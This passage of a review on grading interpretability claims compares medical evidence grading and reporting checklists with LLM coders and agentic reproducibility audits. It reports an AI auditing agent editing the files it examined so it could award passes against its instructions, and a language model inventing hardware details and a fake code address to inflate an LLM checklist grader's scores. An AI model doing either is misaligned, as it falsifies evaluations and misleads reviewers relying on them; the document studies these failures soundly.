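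### Trials against observational studies

GRADE starts randomised trials at high and most observational studies at low, so one would expect their results to differ. *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024), Cochrane's latest review of the question, combined 34 earlier reviews that had compared the two kinds of study on the same medical questions. The average ratio of the effect in trials to the effect in observational studies was 1.08 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.15). If observational studies found a risk ratio of 0.80, trials would on average find about 0.86. For drugs alone, the ratio was 1.12.

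The average difference is small, but an average can hide large differences in opposite directions. If trials found twice the observational effect on one question and half of it on another, the average ratio would be 1, even though the observational estimate was off by a factor of two each time. In 11 of the 34 reviews, the two kinds of study disagreed even on average, and the results varied far more than chance would explain (I² was 69%). Toews and colleagues rated their own evidence low using GRADE, taking off one level for risk of bias and one for inconsistency.

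They conclude that when results conflict, people should look beyond study design to differences in the patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes. This supports using design as a starting point that raters can revise, rather than letting it settle the rank as the older hierarchies did.

The equivalent comparison for interpretability would count how often probes and interventions agree across many claims tested with both. The two methods conflict in some cases, such as the part-of-speech probe on BERT, but no one appears to have done the count, so the belief that interventions deserve a higher tier rests on argument and examples.

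### When the graders are language models

Joshi and colleagues report the largest set of agreement figures in interpretability. They had seven language models place the methods and the wording of 186 published claims on Pearl's ladder.

| What the models coded | Alpha | 95% interval | All seven agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rung of the method | 0.66 | 0.53 to 0.77 | 70% |
| Rung of the wording | 0.56 | 0.48 to 0.62 | 34% |
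| Gap between the two | 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.61 | 41% |
| Confidence in the coding | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 | 6% |

Joshi and colleagues set 0.6 as the minimum for both rungs before they saw the data. Agreement reached that minimum for the method but not for the wording. This matches the pattern in medicine, since a coder can usually look up whether a paper used a probe or a patch, but has to judge what "represents" means in a given sentence.

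The disagreement affects the study's main result, that 53.5% of claims were worded more strongly than the method supported. The interval around that figure accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of coder. DeepSeek V3 found such a gap in 34% of the claims and Mistral Large in 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 had done the original coding under human oversight, and when it coded the same claims again from a single fixed prompt, its figure fell to 42%.

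Higher agreement would not have been strong evidence that the judgments were correct either. The seven models were trained on overlapping collections of text that include the interpretability literature and its usual phrasing. They all received the same codebook and worked examples, and they judged claims that one model had already picked out of the papers. They could therefore agree because they shared a misreading. In the extreme case, two copies of one model would make all the same mistakes and still score a kappa of 1. The two Claude models agreed with each other more than any other pair did on the method, the wording and the gap. Joshi and colleagues call the exercise a "consistency check" and not a guarantee of validity.

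People adjudicated about 25 claims, which is a better kind of check. But these claims came from the five papers used for the worked examples, so the models had already been shown how to code those papers. A stronger test would compare the models with several independent experts on papers that were not used as examples.

### When the graders are people

Lin and Liu had two people code 30 papers for whether authors disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.

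| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it test whether they could be false? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a score stand in for an argument? | 77% | 0.43 |

The last two rows have the same raw agreement but different kappas, because the coders would have agreed more often by chance on the question about scores. On the question about assumptions, alpha was 0.14, well below the kappa. That happens when two coders use the categories at different rates, and Lin and Liu report that theirs disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counts as partial disclosure. A second coder later recoded the 30 papers and chose "partial" much more often. The new codes matched the settled ones barely better than chance on assumptions (0.08) and poorly on scores (0.25).

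Lin and Liu argue that the low figure strengthens their case because it shows that papers don't state their assumptions where readers can find them. They may be right, but the figure could also be low because the coding rule was vague or because the coders saw only abstracts. Having the coders code a few full papers that contain a clearly labelled list of assumptions would help separate these explanations.

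Both studies concern how authors write. No published study appears to have had two people independently assign Mechanistic Validity's tiers, TRUST's ratings or Lan and colleagues' letters and compared the results.

### One scheme, two orders

Several pages of the Mechanistic Validity site grade the same claims, which makes the site a small, accidental test of whether grades agree. As of May 2026, the pages did not always give the same claim the same grade, and they also disagreed on the order of the tiers. The *Verdicts* page puts "mechanistically supported" at tier 3 and "triangulated" at tier 4, while *The Five Validity Types* puts "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported".

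The two pages differ in their requirements as well as their numbering. Suppose several independent methods point to the same circuit, but nobody has checked whether the main measurement is reliable. Under *The Five Validity Types*, the claim can count as triangulated, because that page lists measurement among the things still open at that tier. Under *Verdicts*, the claim cannot rise above tier 2, because tier 3 already requires a reliable measurement.

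The pages also disagree about whether any work has reached the top grade, "validated". *The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper in the field has. The *Verdicts* page gives two examples that have, the network that adds on a clock face and a theory of how small networks pack many features into few dimensions. The *Case Studies* page of Mechanistic Validity agrees with *Verdicts* on this, but not on two lower-graded findings about GPT-2: a circuit for comparing years, and heads that stop the model from copying the wrong word. *Verdicts* presents both as typical of tier 3, while *Case Studies* puts them in tier 2.

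The site's pages place the same claim in different tiers, even though whoever wrote them knew the rules and had the evidence at hand. Outside graders would probably disagree at least as often. Some contradictions are to be expected in a young site under revision, and these would be easy to correct. Until the pages match, anyone who cites a tier from this scheme should list the conditions the claim has met as well as the label.

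### The missing study

Joshi and colleagues came close to testing whether grading predicts replication. They recorded whether later work had replicated each claim, partly replicated it or failed to, based on citations, code repositories, forum posts and authors' own retrospectives. Their analysis program can compare these outcomes with other features of the claims, but that step is switched off, and they do not report whether replication is related to the gap in wording. Their examples show no clear pattern, since one paper with carefully matched wording had held up and so had the one that described itself as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm. They have released the annotations, so somebody else could run the comparison.

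It would still not test the tiers, because the gap measures wording and not strength of evidence, so a weak result described modestly has no gap. Testing the tiers requires something closer to Gartlehner's design, in which graders judge each claim on the evidence available when it appeared, and other people then check which claims held up.

The test used in medicine needs some changes to work for interpretability. Gartlehner's graders did not know how the later trials had turned out, but interpretability is such a small field that anyone qualified to grade the 26-head circuit for indirect objects will recognise it with the names removed and will know what later researchers said about it. Using language models as graders doesn't solve this, because their training data includes the later papers. Researchers could look for obscure older claims, but it would be better to grade new claims as they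 appear and check them a year later. The wait could be even shorter, since rerunning an ablation takes hours, not the years needed for a new drug trial.

At least two people should grade each claim independently, and the researchers should publish how well the graders agreed on each criterion and on the tier. The graders should also record an overall impression before reading the grading rules. If these first impressions predict which claims hold up as well as the tiers do, the tiers add no predictive value, though they may still be useful for listing gaps in the evidence.

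A separate team that has not seen the grades should then test every claim on new prompts, with another form of ablation, and against the best rival explanation it can devise. The team should decide in advance what counts as failure. Published replications are not enough, because researchers mostly replicate famous claims. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, which covers 346 meta-analyses, is a useful precedent. Its main outcome includes how often randomized and nonrandomized studies disagreed about the direction or size of an effect, so opposite errors cannot cancel out as they do in an average.

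Mechanistic Validity's higher tiers require bolder claims, which could fail more often even with better evidence. The testing team would therefore have to ask the same questions about every claim, such as whether the component matters at all and whether it can produce the behaviour alone, and score the answers separately.

The main obstacle may be the small number of graded claims. Suppose 80% of highly graded claims survive and 50% of poorly graded ones do. A study would need about 39 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. *Case Studies* grades 13 claims, and only three are above tier 2. A first study would therefore have to compare tier 1 with tier 2, or grade many more claims than anyone has so far.

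## Do tiers reward rigor or only add boxes to tick?

Nobody appears to have tested whether grading interpretability claims changes how researchers work. Journals and conferences have tried something similar for years by asking authors to complete checklists, and several groups have measured the results. A checklist is simpler than a set of tiers, but it also tempts authors to meet the requirements without running better experiments.

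### How a tier could help and how it could backfire

When a tier has stated conditions, researchers can see which experiment is missing. For the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small, one missing experiment was a check of whether ablating the heads damages other tasks. Tiers also help outsiders such as a hospital manager, who may not know that a probe can read information the model never uses, but can see that a claim sits in the lowest of five tiers. They give researchers a reason to run controls, too. At present, someone who ablates random components of the same size spends extra time on a test that can only weaken the result. If the claim can't move up a tier without that test, running it is worth the time.

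The harm comes from the same incentive. If graders ask only whether a control exists, a careless control earns as much as a careful one and takes less time. The label then tells readers less. Suppose that half of all claims are true, and that 80% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones come with a successful control. (These numbers are invented.) A reader who sees a successful control can put the probability that the claim is true at

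80 ÷ (80 + 30) = 73%.

Now a tier makes the control compulsory, and many researchers choose an easy version that 95% of true claims and 85% of false ones pass. The same ticked box now means

95 ÷ (95 + 85) = 53%,

which is hardly better than knowing nothing. More papers have controls, but readers learn less from them.

Tiers can also change what people study. Both claims in the top tier of Mechanistic Validity's case studies concern toy models, since nobody can account for every component of a chat model. A researcher who wanted high grades would have reason to study small networks and arithmetic, even if safety depended on understanding larger ones. Exploratory work would also suffer if reviewers treated "proposed" as a failing grade. Nanda and colleagues' account of how a network does modular addition, for example, began with a pattern they had not expected.

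### A randomised trial in animal research

The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, list what a paper on animal experiments should report, such as how the researchers chose the number of animals and whether the person measuring the outcome knew which animals had received the treatment. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but endorsement alone achieved little. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* compared papers on anaesthesia, pain relief and animal welfare in journals that did and did not support the guidelines. In 2015 the two sets of journals did not differ significantly in how many items their papers fully reported. In the supporting journals, 13% of papers described how the researchers had allocated animals to groups, compared with 20% in the others.

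In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested a stronger measure. They randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE. In one group, the journal's staff asked authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page where the manuscript addressed each item. The staff told authors that the manuscript could not advance without the checklist and sent one reminder, but then let the manuscript through with or without it. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Authors, academic editors and reviewers did not know about the trial.

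The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Trained assessors, who did not know which group each came from, scored them on 38 items:

| Result | Usual process (340 papers) | Checklist requested (332 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that met every item | 0 | 0 |
| Median share of relevant items met | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Reported the animals' living conditions | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Reported whether they assigned animals at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
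| Reported blinded assessment of the outcome | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Median days in the editorial office | 6 | 9 |

Only one of the 38 items, the one on living conditions such as lighting, temperature and food, improved by more than chance would explain. The row on random assignment comes from a later exploratory analysis, which Hair and colleagues did not test for significance.

Of the 332 papers, 301 had a completed checklist, and those did no better than the group as a whole, so authors ignoring the request doesn't explain the result. Even with a completed checklist, these papers left out most of what it listed. The trial can't exclude small benefits, because Hair and colleagues designed it to detect changes as large as a rise from 30% to 50% on an item. They argue that smaller gains would not justify the extra work for authors.

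### When reporting did improve

In May 2013, journals in the Nature group made a checklist compulsory for life-science papers at the revision stage. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared articles from before and after the change with similar articles in other journals. It focused on four measures against bias in animal studies: random assignment, blinding, sample-size calculation, and an account of any excluded animals. The share of Nature-group articles that covered all the measures relevant to them rose from none of 203 to 31 of 189 (16.4%). In the other journals, it was one of 164 before the change and one of 189 after.

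A general trend across journals therefore can't explain the improvement. But the checklist was part of a wider change in editorial policy, and the study could not separate the checklist's effect from that of the other changes. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* used the journal *Cell* as its comparison and also linked the Nature checklist to better reporting, but statements about the animals' sex did not increase significantly in either journal.

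Much of the Nature improvement came from researchers stating that they had not taken a measure. An article complied if it said whether the researchers had used blinding, even if they had not. The share of articles reporting blinding rose from 4.0% to 22.8%. Among articles that did not report blinding, the share that included a statement about it rose from 1.6% to 55.3%. Of the 115 articles that complied after the change, 73 did so without reporting blinding. Of the 117 that complied on sample-size calculations, 90 did so without reporting a calculation.

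These statements are useful, even if they look like box-ticking. A reader who learns that nobody was blinded can trust the result less, and a GRADE rater no longer has to guess whether anyone was. Interpretability researchers could likewise state in one sentence that they never ran their method on an untrained network. The Nature figures don't show how much the experiments themselves improved, because they don't separate any researchers who started to use blinding from those who only started to mention it.

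The Nature checklist was shorter than the one PLOS ONE requested, with 10 items against ARRIVE's 38 by Hair and colleagues' count. Authors also received it during revision, when they had more to lose by refusing. No study has shown which difference mattered.

### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced its checklist in 2019, along with a policy on submitting code and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*). Other conferences followed.

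In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. They recorded whether each paper documented seven things that help others repeat the work, including its code, data and hardware. The share of experimental papers that documented at least five rose from 8% to 43%. They conclude that the improvement began before the checklists and reflects a broader move towards open science.

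Their figures for individual conferences are more mixed. The table gives the average yearly change, in percentage points, in the share of papers that documented each item:

| Item | NeurIPS, before its checklist | NeurIPS, after | AAAI, before its checklist | AAAI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open code | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Open datasets | 2.8 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| How the data were split | 0.3 | 2.1 | 5.1 | −3.2 |
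| Set-up of the experiment | −0.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 | −1.4 |
| Hardware | 0.8 | 11.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Code sharing grew at the same pace before and after the checklists, which supports Coakley and colleagues. But NeurIPS papers began to describe their hardware much more often, which the NeurIPS checklist covers. Authors can add a sentence about hardware after the experiments are over, as they can about the living conditions of laboratory animals. The figures for AAAI, another large AI conference, include only four years of data from after its checklist was introduced. Authors may also choose conferences partly by their requirements, so trends like these can't establish what the checklists caused.

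Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the proportion of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. To get these numbers, they multiplied the proportion of papers with open code and data by success rates from an earlier study, instead of rerunning any papers. That study had reproduced six of seven papers that shared both and five of 15 that shared only data. The estimate has to rise whenever sharing rises, so it can't show whether the results became more reliable.

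*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) analysed 10,405 checklists completed by authors for language technology conferences. Most reviewers called the checklist useful, and authors may have reported more after it was introduced. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, except those with "yes" for every item. The researchers suspect that many of those answers were untrue.

More recent evidence comes from EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference that published the checklists of its accepted papers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined all 73,922 answers, 23 for each of 3,214 papers. Authors had to explain each "no" answer, and 44.9% of these explanations were empty, too brief or otherwise poor. In 6% of the checklists, the answers contradicted one another. These figures show careless form-filling but not careless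 research, since a good experimenter may still rush through a form that nobody seems to read.

### GRADE as a seal of approval

Even a demanding grading scheme can make weak studies look credible. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a reader's letter to *The BMJ* responding to Guyatt's 2025 introduction to Core GRADE, complains that people often use GRADE "to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies". Its example is breast cancer screening. It calls the trials "randomised but effectively uncontrolled" because the screened groups also received the diagnosis and treatment that followed from screening. The US Preventive Services Task Force nevertheless recommends screening with a grade of B, whereas the letter prefers "insufficient evidence".

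The example is weak support for the complaint. The letter acknowledges that nobody formally applied GRADE to breast screening, and the task force uses its own letter grades. A GRADE rater who shared the writer's doubts could lower the rating for risk of bias or indirectness. The broader worry is still reasonable, because a guideline panel that wants to recommend a treatment can overlook a flaw and publish a rating that looks rigorous, and most readers will see only the rating.

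Guyatt and the other developers of Core GRADE offer clearer guidance, which should help confused raters. It will do less about raters who want a particular answer, because GRADE relies on judgment at every step. The letter also argues that when trials have flaws, guidelines should call for better trials. Interpretability graders could do the same now by naming the most useful missing experiment alongside every grade.

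### A scorecard that reads the explanation

Lan and colleagues warn against "a false sense of rigor when a study passes a checklist". A simple tool in their own appendix is a good example of the danger. A language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and checks whether the text contains clear evidence on each of ten points. It must mark a point as failed if the evidence is missing or unclear.

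In a trial of the tool, a toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit passed eight of ten points. It failed the other two because it did not mention different random starting points or what happens when two components are equally good candidates for removal. Both omissions matter because either could mean that an equally good circuit exists elsewhere. The tool works as a reminder to an author who has forgotten a test.

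Reading "eight out of ten" as a grade would be misleading. One of the eight passes is for claiming that the circuit is minimal, so the explanation got a point for making the claim under examination. The other passes depend on statements in the text about sufficiency, necessity, interventions and baselines, and the tool does not run any tests itself. A sentence reporting that random circuits did much worse could pass whether the comparison was careful, careless or never run. In Lan and colleagues' imagined audit of the heart-attack study, the auditors found the flaw only by recalculating the results, which a tool that reads the write-up could not have done.

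Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, tested how easily authors could exploit such a reader. Before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline, authors made 234 submissions to an assistant built on GPT-4, which compared their checklist answers with the text of their papers. Over 70% of survey respondents found the assistant useful, although 20 of the 52 who described problems mentioned inaccuracy. Of the 35 authors who described changes they would make, 14 planned to write better justifications on the checklist, which was the most common change, and only six planned to add details about experiments, datasets or computing.

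Goldberg and colleagues then had another language model rewrite the justifications to raise the assistant's scores, without changing the papers. After three attempts, scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewriting model described hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and supplied a placeholder address for code that did not exist, and the assistant gave these answers full marks. No model can tell from text alone whether somebody ran an experiment, though one newer than GPT-4 might notice more. The NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", as *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) puts it.

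### Running the experiments again

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces an AI agent that instead evaluates interpretability research by running the code. Given the report, code and data, the agent checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, repeats the experiments, and tries the findings on new inputs or another model. It records passes and failures on a checklist, in the same format as Lan and colleagues' scorecard, but bases them on different evidence.

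The researchers tested the agent on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI research agents and 10 written by people. A human expert graded each project with the same checklist.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between agent and expert | Above 80% |
| Agreement when the agent saw only the report, or could not run the code | About 45% |
| Problems the expert found | 87, of which the agent found 67 |
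| Problems only the agent found | 51 |
| Average time for an expert | 2.2 hours, often more than 3.35 for work by people |
| Typical time for the agent | Under 30 minutes, or about an hour for work by people |

Some of the problems would have been hard to find by reading. In one project, an AI agent calculated a score from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The score was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset. In another project, on the indirect-object task, the report concluded that the results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. The human experts also caught problems the agent missed, such as a figure that was presented as an average over several tasks but came from just one.

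These results make a good case for running the code, but the exact numbers should be treated with caution. The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and each project had only one grader. The agreement figure is a raw percentage, not corrected for chance. Bai and colleagues also ran the agent three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which inflates the number of extra problems. Some of the 51 may be false alarms, although the experts rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5.

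More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Many of those failures involved missing software packages or mismatched arrays, which make research hard to repeat but don't show that a claim is false. AI agents wrote two thirds of the projects, so the rate is weak evidence about published papers.

In early versions, the agent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to examine so that it could award a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tightened the instructions, which nearly stopped the behaviour. They also had the impression, which they did not measure, that the agent found more problems when it had no checklist and could look anywhere.

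*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a similar audit that a machine-learning conference has since tried on its own submissions. Authors list each experimental figure and table in their paper, with a link to the code that produces it. An agent runs what it can within a set budget and compares the output with the published result. Authors receive any problems that seem to need action, respond, and get a second assessment. An author can still fill in an entry carelessly, but an agent may then run the code behind it.

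### Too young, or changing too fast?

Some researchers would object to any official standard because they fear the field is still too young to know what good practice is, and that early rules would discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues partly agree. They think interpretability benefited from starting without fixed rules, and that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it. But they want work on standards to begin now, because early drafts would show where researchers disagree, and because a field that keeps growing without standards may become too large and varied to organise later.

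A second objection is that methods change so quickly that any standard for them will soon be useless. Lan and colleagues reply that broad approaches such as patching, steering and circuit discovery are likely to last, just as good programming habits have survived many changes of software. They also propose keeping the guidelines in documents that researchers can revise at any time.

Recent history supports both sides, depending on how specific a standard is. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues recommended testing methods that explain image classifiers on models with random weights. Seven years later, Heap and colleagues applied the same check to sparse autoencoders, a quite different tool, and showed the weakness of automated feature scores, so a general rule from 2018 would still have been useful. A 2022 rule requiring a circuit to recover a set share of the logit difference, such as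 80%, would have been harder to defend over time, because Miller and colleagues later showed how much the score depends on the kind of ablation. General questions seem to stay useful longer than particular thresholds, so a scheme should fix the questions and let the thresholds change.

Researchers on the forums where much of this debate takes place also disagree about which field's standards interpretability should adopt. One argument is that it should borrow from older sciences such as physics or neuroscience, because its current habits come from mainstream machine learning. People in that field can work fast and loosely because public benchmarks soon reveal bad ideas. Interpretability has no benchmark for whether researchers have understood a network, so the same habits leave mistakes uncorrected.

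Borrowing methods from other fields has risks too. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, researchers applied the standard tools of neuroscience, including ablation, to a simple computer chip whose workings are completely known. The results looked plausible but missed how the chip works. Other forum users conclude that interpretability should build its own benchmarks from networks with known mechanisms. But if researchers train a network naturally, they can't be sure what it learned, and if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, it may not resemble natural networks. Failing on such benchmarks is a reason to doubt a method, but passing is weaker evidence that the method works on natural networks.

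The most sceptical view is that the field lacks important questions it can answer step by step, and that anyone who wants to predict a network's behaviour can run it. Better grading would not fix a badly chosen question and could hide the problem, because a well-supported claim about something unimportant would still receive a high tier.

### Choices that would limit box-ticking

A scheme is less likely to become paperwork if graders publish the reasons for each grade. From a short list of tests passed, failed and not attempted, readers can see whether a specificity test failed or nobody ran one, which they cannot learn from "Tier 2" alone. Such a list also allows authors to admit a gap without seeming evasive, as many did in the Nature journals. Publishing the reasons also lets outsiders check the graders. Jinnath and Zhao could find contradictory answers only because EMNLP had released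 its checklists. The numbered assumptions that Lin and Liu ask authors to disclose could be part of the published reasons, with or without a rank.

Each test also needs a criterion for quality. In one of the projects that Bai and colleagues examined, the AI researcher compared its circuit with random components, so a grader who looked only for the comparison would have ticked the box. But ablating the circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components, which counted against the claim. A useful criterion would state how many random sets to try and by how much the circuit must beat them. Mechanistic Validity already sets thresholds of this kind for necessity. Length requirements are much less useful. Jinnath and Zhao suggest a minimum word count for explanations, but extra words are easy to generate, and authors who resubmitted to the NeurIPS assistant more than doubled the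 length of over half the justifications they changed.

A grading system also has to allow grades to be lowered, and somebody has to notice when they should be. Mechanistic Validity has rules for lowering a grade, but a grader has to return to the claim to apply them. Lan and colleagues propose software that records which assumptions and earlier results each claim depends on. If one turns out to be false, the program marks the claim as doubtful and alerts the people who follow it. Such a record would have been useful when Heap and colleagues published their results on random networks, because nobody had a list of the findings that relied on automated scores alone.

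Exploratory work needs a separate track, so that a paper that reports a curious pattern doesn't get the same label as one that made a strong claim and tested it badly. The Nature study offers a precedent, since its assessors treated the four measures against bias as not relevant to studies that tested no hypothesis. Researchers could abuse this track by calling everything exploratory. To prevent that, graders could require papers on the track to describe observations without claiming a mechanism, and require new data for any later claim.

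Finally, the scheme has to add little work. The ARRIVE request added a median of three days in the editorial office and improved one item, and Hair and colleagues recommend shorter lists that focus on what matters most. Random checks would also limit the work. If a workshop fully reran 30 of 300 papers, chosen at random, the reruns would take people about 100 hours at the pace of Bai and colleagues' experts. An author who ticked a box for a control that nobody ran would have a one in ten chance of being caught. An AI agent could rerun many of the remaining papers at low cost.

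The same workshop could find out whether tiers work by randomly assigning submissions to a graded or an ungraded process, as PLOS ONE did with the ARRIVE checklist. It would need about 93 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of papers that include a sound control. The organisers should also have another team test a sample of claims from both groups, because tiers are supposed to improve experiments as well as reporting, and the ARRIVE trial measured only what authors reported.
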